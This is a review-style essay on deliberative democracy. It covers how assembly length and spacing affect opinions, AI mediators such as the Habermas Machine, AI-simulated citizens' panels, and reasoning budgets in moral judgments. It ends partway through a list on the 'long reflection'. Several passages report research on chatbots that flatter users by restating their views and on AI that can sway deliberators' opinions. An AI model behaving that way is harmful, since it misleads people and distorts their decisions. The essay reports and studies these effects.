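In this case, a slow deliberation could reach a different and worse conclusion than a fast one. If the distrust was justified, members who vote after twelve weeks have lost relevant information that members who vote after eight days still have. An organiser can reduce this risk, with almost no added time, by telling members who pays each speaker before the speech and again in the notes for the final vote.

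### Spreading study over days

Memory research gives the best-established reason for not packing sessions together. People who study material in several spaced sessions later remember more of it than people who study for the same total time in one block. Psychologists call this the *spacing effect*. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined several hundred comparisons. On average, people recalled about 47 per cent of the material after spaced study and 37 per cent after the same study in one block. The best gap was longer when people had to remember the material for longer.

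That last finding seems to favour the four-weekend version of the car-ban assembly, whose members should still know their reasons a year later. But most of the experiments tested memory for words, word pairs or facts, and people studied the same items in each session. An assembly hears new speakers every day, so spreading the days out gives no spacing benefit unless members return to the earlier evidence.

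A packed assembly held over eight consecutive days still includes seven nights, so it differs from study in one block. The relevant comparison is between gaps of a day and gaps of several weeks, and the average difference of ten points doesn't apply to that. Organisers could also create some spacing by starting each morning with a review of the main evidence from the days before.

Remembering the evidence may not be enough to preserve an opinion. A year after the event in Kaposvár, participants still knew more about matters such as the rules for welfare benefits than they had before it, but their support for giving benefits to everyone in need had mostly disappeared.

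### Too short, or pulled back

People may return to their earlier opinions after a deliberative weekend because they did not have enough time to form strong new ones, or because their ordinary surroundings influence them again, however long they have deliberated. If the first explanation is right, compressing deliberation makes the resulting opinions less likely to last, and surveys taken on the closing day would not show this. If the second is right, adding more weekends would do little to prevent reversion.

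The climate assemblies lasted longer and their effects persisted, which fits the first explanation, but in Edmonton the members' surroundings could also explain the persistence. Members had been more enthusiastic than the general public, and deliberation brought them closer to the public's view. Boulianne and colleagues point out that going home would have reinforced their new doubts. They also describe a one-day event on energy run by Hall, Wilson and Newman, where average support for renewable energy was 4.1 before the event and 3.8 at a delayed follow-up. Only one of the changes in that study was statistically significant, but the pattern resembles Edmonton's, where the panel met for six days.

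The length of an event also can't explain why some of its effects last and others don't. After the same hours of discussion, the same Republicans kept most of their change on challenges by parties but less than half of their change on online registration. In Dallas, the change on health care lasted, while the much larger change on foreign policy nearly disappeared. This could be because people heard different things about each issue afterwards, or because they had tied some opinions more firmly to their other beliefs.

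Still, the British members moved further from public opinion after their assembly ended, although the influence of the people around them should have moved them closer to it. They may have partly changed their surroundings. Of the 79 members who answered either of the later surveys, 68 per cent said they paid more attention to climate news and 63 per cent said they discussed the subject more with people they knew. Like the Dallas participants who went on learning about Congress, they seem to have continued the process on their own. Six weekends may be better than one at starting such habits, but the habits may also be easier to keep up when the subject is in the news every week.

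On balance, the evidence that surroundings affect whether opinions last is better than the evidence that an assembly's length does, mainly because nobody has followed up a short and a long assembly on the same question. The researchers who ran the experiment with different timetables could make that comparison by surveying everyone again after a year. If length matters, members of the four-weekend assembly should have reverted to their earlier opinions less than members of the two-weekend one, even in neighbourhoods where nearly everyone opposes the ban. If surroundings matter more, members from those neighbourhoods should have reverted after both assemblies.

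A smaller experiment could test whether people revert because they forget. A year after the assembly, researchers would send half the members a page with the main arguments they had heard on both sides, then ask all the members for their opinion. If the reminder returned those members to their original verdict, they had forgotten their reasons. If it didn't, they had probably changed their minds or had never been persuaded.

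## AI tools that shorten deliberation between people

Longer assemblies cost more, so organisers have begun to use AI to shorten deliberations. Some of these tools take over part of the supporting work, while people still form the opinions and exchange the arguments.

### Where the hours go

How much time a tool saves depends on how much of the deliberation it speeds up. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, points out that AI makes the mediator faster, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion continues. The table applies this to the car-ban assembly's 56 hours of meetings. The hours are invented.

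| Part of the assembly | Hours | What AI can do | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and hearing evidence | 12 | Turn briefing packs into podcasts or videos | 12 |
| Questioning experts | 10 | Merge similar questions from every table | 9 |
| Talking in small groups | 20 | Keep time and share out turns | 20 |
| Drafting recommendations | 10 | Write and revise drafts | 3 |
| Ranking and voting | 4 | Pick out the drafts most likely to win support | 3 |
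| Total | 56 | | 47 |

The assembly saves nine hours, about a sixth of the total. Even if drafting took no time, the other 46 hours would remain. To save much more, the organisers would have to cut how much members read, listen or talk. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) approve of AI that turns a dense briefing pack into a podcast, but warn against AI that gives members ready-made conclusions.

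*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists 54 events with at least a hundred participants on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which hosts discussions by video. The small-group time scheduled for a typical participant ranged from about 40 minutes to seven and a half hours, not counting any reading or expert panels. Many people spent less time than scheduled. In the 2022 poll on virtual worlds, organisers scheduled five hours, but the 7,863 people they assigned to groups spent an average of 2.4 hours there, presumably because some left early or never came.

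An online event also leaves out travel, coffee breaks, shared meals and the night between two days of meetings. Gelauff and colleagues, who designed the platform, say they have not managed to reproduce the camaraderie of those moments online. But the same technology can lengthen a deliberation. Some organisers have spread the sessions over several weeks of evenings, which few could afford if everyone had to travel each time.

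### From five opinions to one statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator from Google DeepMind that takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five people, who never spoke to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a group went through six steps:

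1. Each member had five minutes to write a private paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that member had written.
4. The software combined the predicted rankings as if in an election, and showed the group the drafts that did best.
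5. Members ranked these drafts themselves, then privately criticised the winner.
6. The machine used the critiques to write new drafts. Members ranked those too, and finally chose between the first winner and the revised one.

All this took about fifteen minutes per question. The machine wrote its statements within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

The simulated election can favour compromise. Suppose the machine has three drafts about the car ban: a full ban (A), a ban with permits for residents and deliveries (B), and no ban (C). It predicts these rankings for a group of five:

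| Number of members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

B has the fewest first places, but three of the five members prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so it wins under the Schulze method, which elects any option that beats every other option head to head. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives this method as an example of how the machine can count the votes. Whatever method is used must also keep near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

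### What the groups agreed on

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators were amateurs, though they had some training and could earn a generous bonus for every winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

In other groups, members also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by the gap between the percentage who agreed with a proposal and the percentage who disagreed, so a group of five split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority.

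Exposure to other people's opinions did not have this effect by itself. In another 75 groups, members rated one another's paragraphs instead of a group statement, and agreement stayed the same. In rounds where the human mediator's statement won, opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine's, which suggests that a good shared statement may matter more than who writes it or how quickly. That comparison was exploratory and includes only the rounds that humans won.

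The agreement may be partly about wording. After 60 per cent of the questions, members said their view hadn't changed, and after 30 per cent they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet 67 per cent of the time they chose the final group statement over their own paragraph as the best expression of their current view. Some presumably chose it because it expressed an opinion they already held in better words, or because it was vague enough to accept. People often fail to notice changes in their own opinions, as the Finnish mini-publics showed, so the 60 per cent figure may be too high. Niemeyer's index, which compares people's reasons with their preferences, would be a better check than asking them whether their view had changed.

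Members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time, but possibly only because they had put more work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 245 people write critiques and then judge two kinds of new draft, one that used the critiques and one that ignored them. People judged the drafts that used the critiques to be better.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to mirror the British population. Its members considered nine questions, including ones on immigration, prisons and Brexit, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

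At about twenty minutes per question, this is far quicker than any of the assemblies in earlier sections, mostly because its members heard no experts and had no phase for establishing facts. The surveys came immediately before and after each session, so they can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

### Moderation without a moderator

On the Stanford platform, software moderates groups of 8 to 15 people. It queues speakers, limits the length of each turn and moves the group through an agenda. It also privately nudges quiet members, sometimes by suggesting an argument the group has hardly discussed. Much of this is timekeeping, which needs little AI.

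An earlier comparison found that participants were about as satisfied with the Stanford platform as with a similar in-person event, but their opinions could still have moved differently. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial by Grönlund and others that tested this by randomly assigning people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed the result under harder technical conditions.

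Similar average shifts don't mean that the same people would have changed their minds, as the Fast B version of the car-ban vote showed. Still, random assignment makes the Finnish trial much better evidence than satisfaction surveys. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reached a compatible conclusion in 2025 after running 36 workshops on AI in public services, half of them online. All followed the same three-and-a-half-hour design, and Nesta found no evidence that meeting in person was better. An organiser can probably save on travel and moderators without changing the outcome much. Whether shorter sessions would change it is a separate question.

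### Ten minutes with a chatbot

AI can also discuss a question with one person at a time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued against the theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

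Later experiments tested whether people change their minds because they trust a machine to be objective. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect also appeared when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar experiment in which researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human. The chatbots reduced belief "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". The researchers slowed the system down to make the human label believable, so participants given that label also waited longer.

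Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject because the evidence against them is often overwhelming. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) examined ordinary policy questions such as tax, voting rules and nuclear power. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots, most about one of twelve policy topics and a control group about travel. They compared the results with four earlier deliberative polls, including the 2019 weekend in Dallas.

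The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Of the 65 proposals, those that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations, and the control group showed no such pattern. So ten minutes with a chatbot can shift average opinion in broadly the same direction as a long event with briefing papers, experts and other people.

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't shrink after the chatbot conversations. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after people talked to a chatbot, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear.

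Matching a deliberative poll's last-day results is also a limited achievement, since most of the change in Dallas later faded. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of their conversations last longer.

### Persuasion or deliberation

The persistence of a fast change of mind doesn't show whether it came from deliberation or persuasion. Someone talking to the conspiracy chatbot does weigh reasons. They present their own evidence and read replies to it, which is more than many members do during a speech. But the researchers chose the conclusion beforehand, and the chatbot argued for only one side.

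That matters less when the theory is false, because there is a correct answer to move towards. The car ban may have no correct answer. One way to test a chatbot is to run it twice, telling it to argue for the ban the first time and against it the second. If it moved members equally far in both directions, their verdict would depend on who wrote the instructions.

There is reason to worry that AI tools could sway the people deliberating. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites experiments in which AI-written messages changed policy attitudes as effectively as human-written ones, and others in which conversations with AI changed people's voting preferences. Hewitt and colleagues report that the shifts in their study were modest compared with those from chatbots instructed to persuade.

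People may not notice when a chatbot serves them badly. According to Enríquez and colleagues, chatbots that agreed with users made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Users thought these chatbots were unbiased, but saw bias in equally one-sided chatbots that disagreed with them. Someone who is pleased with a conversation may therefore only have heard their own opinion fluently restated.

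A chatbot can also ask questions without supplying arguments. In an earlier experiment by Enríquez, an AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their views but gave them no new information, and their views became less extreme. The mere thought effect would predict the opposite. The result also differs from Blumenau's finding that writing down reasons made no difference. Enríquez attributes the change to people taking other perspectives into account, which the AI's follow-up questions may have encouraged more than a blank box on a form would.

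### Time as the only difference

Enríquez and colleagues recommend using AI to make information easier to access, but say the work of understanding others and revising one's beliefs "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. They cite Fishkin and colleagues' study of the Dallas weekend, but that study had no faster version for comparison.

None of the studies of AI tools described here held the material constant and varied only the time.

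| Comparison | What stayed the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Human moderators and the Stanford platform | Topics | Moderator and setting |
| Nesta's workshops | Material and length | Setting |
| Human mediators and the Habermas Machine | Members' opinions | Who wrote the statement, and how fast |
| Drafts with and without critiques | Members' time and effort | Whether the machine used the critiques |
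| Chatbots and deliberative polls | Policy proposals | Material, company and time |

In the experiment on critiques, by contrast, members spent the same time whichever draft they judged, and they preferred the one that incorporated more of what they had written. This fits the idea that the amount of material processed matters more than the time that passes. But the result concerns the quality of a text, and the same might not hold for members' own opinions.

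In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment with about 400 Finnish students. It varies whether AI helps them learn and whether it helps combine their viewpoints. The design can separate the effects of these two uses of AI, but it doesn't isolate the effect of time. Researchers could test that fairly easily with the Habermas Machine by holding back a finished statement for a night or a week and then asking for critiques as usual.

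### Deliberation for thousands

Much of the case for AI-assisted deliberation is that it can include more people, since a human mediator can combine five opinions but not a thousand. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues start from Fishkin's point that it is hard to combine participation by everyone, an equal say for each person and careful thought.

They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of the common ground at each table. It would then combine the statements from ten tables at a time, and finally the ten results. Each tenfold increase in people would add only one layer, or another quarter of an hour if every layer took as long as in the original experiment. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, making it easier to catch an opinion the machine had invented.

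Enríquez and colleagues make a similar argument based on cost. AI can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, and each extra participant adds little cost beyond computing, which is quickly getting cheaper. But they distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have written from AI that generates the agreement itself, which they think could replace deliberation. On a strict reading, the Habermas Machine is the second kind.

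Critics object that people who never meet have less chance to build trust and empathy. Tessler and colleagues accept this, but reply that private contributions also reduce social pressure and that participants in their experiments almost never felt pushed towards an opinion. They leave open whether a proposal needs trust between members to be good or to survive afterwards, and ask critics to consider the people whom a small assembly excludes. The Finnish trial is somewhat reassuring about meeting by video, but its participants still talked to one another, so it provides little evidence about groups whose members only write to a machine.

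The system might also steer people. Tessler and colleagues respond that the rule for counting votes is explicit and adjustable, and they propose showing members the machine's predictions so that they can correct them. In the 2024 experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The researchers also found no link between the lean of the statements and the direction in which opinions moved. Other AI systems may represent minorities less well. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. If none of the drafts contains a minority's argument, counting the votes fairly can't help that minority.

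*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's criticism that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. A machine that searches for the most acceptable statement may therefore get in the way of people working out their own views. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground means only what people accept for the sake of the conversation, and can include an agreed list of disagreements. They see the statement as material for further discussion. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a council shouldn't treat a fifteen-minute statement as an assembly's verdict.

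Chwalisz and colleagues argue that a group can lose more than it gains from even a good statement if its members haven't worked it out together. They describe facilitators' complaints that handing an AI summary back to a group as "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. They would judge a tool by whether it leaves members better able to deliberate next time.

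Jungherr (2025) warns that deliberation loses legitimacy if certain groups stay away because AI makes them uncomfortable. Their absence could also change the result, as could the absence of the parents who can't manage four weekends.

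## AI models that deliberate in place of people

AI tools saved the car-ban assembly only nine hours, because its members still had to read, listen and talk. To save most of the remaining 47 hours, the organisers would have to replace the members with AI. They could run a *simulated deliberation*, in which AI models play the members and argue with one another, to predict what the real assembly would decide. They could also ask a single model to reason about the car ban and give its own answer. A simulation is useful only if it matches what real people would decide, but a model's own answer could be good even if no assembly would agree with it.

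Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, recommend simulations for training facilitators and for urgent policy advice. They want simulations to support human judgment, not replace it, but a council short of time could easily rely on the simulation alone.

### Rerunning a real deliberation

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) reran it with six language models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. For each model they built 498 agents and gave each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one real survey respondent. The agents answered the opening question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

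The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After the information | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After the discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping it. A prediction that the panel would keep its opening opinion would have been off by 2.2 points, while the closest simulation was off by 10.1.

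When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly stated what the real panel had recommended, so the agents could have copied it. They still did not reach that recommendation when they played the panel's members.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the real panel had a three-day session with experts and moderators, while the agents ran with their reasoning switched off. A richer simulation might do better after the discussion, but that wouldn't explain why the agents' opening answers were already off by up to 32 points.

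A lively transcript is also poor evidence that agents influence one another. Jang and colleagues repeated the exercise with each agent seeing only its own earlier remarks, and the final percentages came within nine points of those from the debates. In another test, they showed agents an argument against their current position, either with a label saying who had made it or with no label. Between 81 and 93 per cent switched sides when the label said the argument was their own previous remark. Presumably far fewer people would do that. In every model, agents were less likely to switch when the label named another participant than when there was no label.

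### Agents that are too alike

Besides the problem with the averages, invented personas can be too similar to each other. Jang and colleagues also compared 640 invented Korean personas with national surveys. Two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people from the same group.

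*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes AI copies of particular people, called *digital twins*. The twins' judgments of fairness were close to people's on average but varied less. Conservatism also predicted opposition to regulation more strongly in the twins than it does in people.

Matching individuals is even harder. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) made AI twins of 341 people from their demographic details and personality scores. The twins rated statements about immigration and fuel, saw others' answers, and could then revise their ratings. Across 12 models, the highest correlation between the twins' first answers and the real people's was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for the revisions was weak in every model. Most models also followed the other participants more than people did.

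More detailed information about each person may make AI twins more accurate. Proma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which twins built from interviews reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Training on real conversations also makes AI models less prone to agree too much. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected half-hour discussions from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Groups of digital twins, which are AI models imitating the participants, agreed with one another far too much by the end. When the researchers trained three small models on the human conversations, the twins converged less, even in groups and on topics left out of the training. They still didn't change their minds quite as people did.

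The most favourable result comes from a study of social networks, *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026), in which a small language model, Mistral-7B, predicted individuals' opinions about COVID-19 and an election with less than half the error of the best classical model. But the classical models are easy to beat, because they are simple formulas in which people's opinions drift towards their neighbours'.

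### Why changes are harder to predict than opinions

A model can learn from its training text what Republicans tend to think about immigration, but far less has been written about how a particular Republican would revise that opinion after hearing both sides. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether models can predict such changes, using data from America in One Room, the 2019 deliberation weekend in Dallas. They gave AI personas of the participants balanced briefings and asked them the same questions before and after.

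The table shows the average change on five questions about the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10. A plus sign means hostility increased. The last row is a forecast that nobody would change.

| | Average change | Distance from the human result |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |
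| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| Forecast of no change | 0 | 0.21 |

A forecast of no change was more accurate than any of the five models. Three of them moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction whichever party its personas supported.

The arguments did not cause all of this movement. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on topics like pasta and chess, the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas both became 0.75 points *less* hostile. An organiser who saw only the Gemini result would probably attribute all 1.36 points to the briefing.

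The real participants had also spent a weekend with their opponents, while the personas only read. If meeting opponents softened the participants' views, reading alone should not be expected to have the same effect. However, an exploratory version in which the personas saw one another's responses gave similar results.

Random variation in people's answers also makes changes hard to predict. If each answer varies randomly by about one point, the difference between two answers varies by about √2, or 1.4 points. That is nearly seven times the average change in Dallas, so even a perfect simulation of someone's thinking would often fail to predict the change in their answers.

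Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, avoided part of this problem by using an online forum where people say when a reply has changed their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight models to play the original poster. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. This is a serious flaw in a simulated assembly, because much of the purpose of a real assembly is to introduce new material.

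### AI groups and human assemblies

Even if AI agents can't imitate particular people, they might reason well as a group. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) measured this with the Deliberative Reason Index, which rises when members' preferences fit their reasons. Groups of five agents discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies, in 1,980 runs across 11 combinations of models and settings.

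| | Human groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Distance between members' views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The agents argued about as respectfully and as well as people in a European deliberative poll, but their discussions did much less to bring preferences into line with reasons. The index rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on contested ones such as Swiss healthcare reform.

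The lack of variety is not very surprising, because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner used the setting that gives the least random answers. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5. In a smaller trial, Flechtner wrote value profiles based on real assembly members, which raised the distance to 27.7, well above the human figure. The index still didn't rise. The agents came to agree more about which considerations mattered, but not about what to do.

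Single models do somewhat better. Flechtner describes a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 models with 526 people who had finished deliberating. The people averaged 0.34 on the index and the models averaged 0.18, but 31 of the models scored about the same as the people.

### Giving one model longer to think

A model that does its own reasoning about the car ban doesn't have to resemble anyone, and its thinking time is easy to adjust. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and many can write out their reasoning before they answer. A *reasoning budget* limits how many tokens this reasoning can use. Developers can raise the budget, or have a model answer several times and compare the results. Researchers call both methods *test-time scaling* because they use more computation when the model answers rather than during training.

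Extra reasoning has helped a lot in mathematics and programming, but only up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment with reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The researchers added the word "Wait" if a model was about to finish early, and cut it off when it reached the limit. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In the accumulation model, enough fair evidence always helps eventually, so the later tokens can't have been equivalent to fresh evidence.

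That may be why *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling several answers and choosing the most common, or having the model review its work, produced more accurate answers than raising the thinking budget alone.

A higher token limit doesn't guarantee more reasoning either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens on average whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low-effort setting used no reasoning tokens in 96.5 per cent of cases. The generosity experiments had a similar problem, because some players missed the deadline.

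### Whether longer reasoning changes moral answers

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios, once with little or no reasoning and once with more. Depending on the model, the yes-or-no verdict changed in 1 to 9 per cent of the scenarios, and the ethical theory the model named as its basis changed in 9 to 19 per cent.

So the models' verdicts seem to have stayed the same while their justifications changed. But when Madur asked each question three times in the same setting, a model's verdicts varied in up to 7 per cent of the scenarios and its theories in 4 to 22 per cent. Madur compared majority answers, which removes only some of this noise, so many of the changes may be due to chance.

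Reasoning also brought the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. Out of ten pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it. But Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed the first time, so some of the increase in agreement would probably have appeared if the models had just answered again.

There is better evidence that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant details, though the improvement is uneven. Madur's scenarios included ten sets in which only details such as a person's religion or nationality varied. With reasoning, three of the five models became more consistent within these sets, and the largest improvement was from three inconsistent sets to one. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reasoning almost removed Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for particular answer words, but a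 similar preference remained in another model.

Kraishan tested seven models for six familiar biases in management decisions, and none became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. One of the biases was *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. An instruction to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five test cases, which longer reasoning did not do. This suggests that adding the right step can help more than adding many extra ones. However, there were only five cases and most of the reasoning was fairly short, so the result is weak evidence about very large reasoning budgets.

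*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) supports this more directly. In models that act against their own moral judgment, reasoning about what was at stake moved their choices closer to that judgment than an equally long task with no moral content did. Raising one model's token limit from 512 to 2,048 left 12 of 16 decisions the same, and the other four didn't all move in the same direction.

A model may sometimes decide before it reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked at a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, and could often tell whether it would use a software tool. When they altered that activity and the choice flipped, the written reasoning often justified the new choice. Choosing a tool isn't a moral question, but *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a related pattern. When a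 model's initial belief was strong, reasoning mostly left its answer unchanged. People did something similar in Bago and De Neys's experiment with moral dilemmas, where most final answers matched the rushed first ones.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

Even if the verdict rarely changes, the extra text might contain better reasons. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests this with 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, such as whether the reasoning mentions a particular person who would be harmed. The score doesn't depend on the verdict. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, the arguments on each side scored about the same.

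The models did well at avoiding harmful advice but met fewer than half the criteria for weighing considerations against each other. Their scores were almost unrelated to their results in mathematics or programming, so the enormous progress in those fields since then does not guarantee progress here.

Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, apparently because they wrote more and so mentioned more of the points on the list. To correct for this, the researchers also calculated

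adjusted score = score × 1,000 / length in characters

The length penalty lowers the score of a 3,000-character piece of reasoning from 60 to 20, but lowers that of a 1,500-character piece only from 45 to 30. The researchers justify the penalty on the grounds that people have limited time for moral decisions. That makes sense for a model advising someone in a hurry, but a model that can write a hundred pages in minutes isn't short of time, and penalizing length hides whatever it gains from writing more. Neither the original score nor the penalized one shows whether a model thought of more considerations or just wrote more of them down.

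### Imitating the time between sessions

*Late but Valuable* (2026) tested models on decisions about when to stop and found that 99 per cent of calls to a model on high effort took no more than 14.2 seconds. In a longer run, a model can add steps, produce dozens of separate answers and argue against each. Unlike people who deliberate over several days, it normally doesn't sleep, calm down or go home to its neighbours before reaching a conclusion.

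Whether a model needs a cooling-off period depends on what it is for. A model reasoning about the car ban for itself may not need one, because it has no anger at the council that needs time to fade. A simulation of furious shopkeepers does need one, because the real shopkeepers might accept a proposal on Sunday that they refused on Saturday.

AI models may be able to imitate some of what happens between sessions. The middle column of the table suggests untested ways to do this, and the last column gives a human result that each would have to reproduce.

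| What happens to people | Possible imitation | Human result to match |
|---|---|---|
| A break frees them from a wrong approach | Start a new run without the earlier reasoning | More and newer uses for an object after a break |
| A first impression fades overnight | Make equal notes on every speech, then answer from the notes in a new run | A strong start no longer favours a box at the garage sale |
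| Anger fades | Add a delay and a distracting task to the agent's story | Many more people accept a low offer, but few do if they have already refused it |
| They talk to neighbours and read the news | Feed in real conversations and news | The shifts between the two Saturdays of the Scottish wind farm juries |

Reproducing a published result would be weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, since the experiment may have been in the model's training data. A better test would be to record the simulation's predictions for a new experiment and then run it with people, half of whom answer at once and half after a night's sleep. The predictions would have to match the difference between the two groups, including the difference in how much opinions vary within each.

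It would also need controls like those Jang and colleagues used. Asking their agents again changed 16 per cent of the answers from their main model, and articles about pasta changed the opinions of Wali and Tayyab's personas. The researchers should therefore compare the simulated night with a plain repeat of the question and an equally long piece of irrelevant text. If all three shift the agents' opinions by the same amount, the imitation of sleep adds nothing. The simulation should also predict opinions more accurately than a forecast that nobody will change, which none of the models did for Dallas or Shin-Kori.

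Because a model reasoning on its own behalf isn't meant to match people, the organisers could instead check whether answering from notes in a new run makes its verdict depend less on which speech came first.

What members do between sessions is the hardest part of deliberation to imitate, because they learn facts that nobody has written down. For example, a member might learn from a local baker that most customers come by bus. A model can invent a baker, but it will base the customers' travel habits on its training text. Someone still has to go and ask how the real customers travel, which takes as long as it did before.

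## Whether centuries of moral reflection could be done in a few years

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that once humanity has made its own extinction very unlikely, all of humanity should take time to work out what it values before making irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems. Ord calls this period the *long reflection*. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson quotes suggestions that it last centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Greaves and colleagues), or perhaps a million years (the philosopher William MacAskill).

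Ord has since explained the idea in replies to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by Wei Dai. Philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have slowly improved people's morals over about three thousand years, and Ord wants that messy process to continue, ideally for thousands more years. He doesn't want to give it a formal structure because that might trap it.

### The argument for a faster reflection

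*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AI could do the same job much sooner. The argument has five premises:

1. Future technology will let people make choices that affect vast numbers of beings for billions of years.
2. Our moral views probably contain serious mistakes. Earlier societies would have taken slavery or segregation to the stars, and they too thought their morals were sound.
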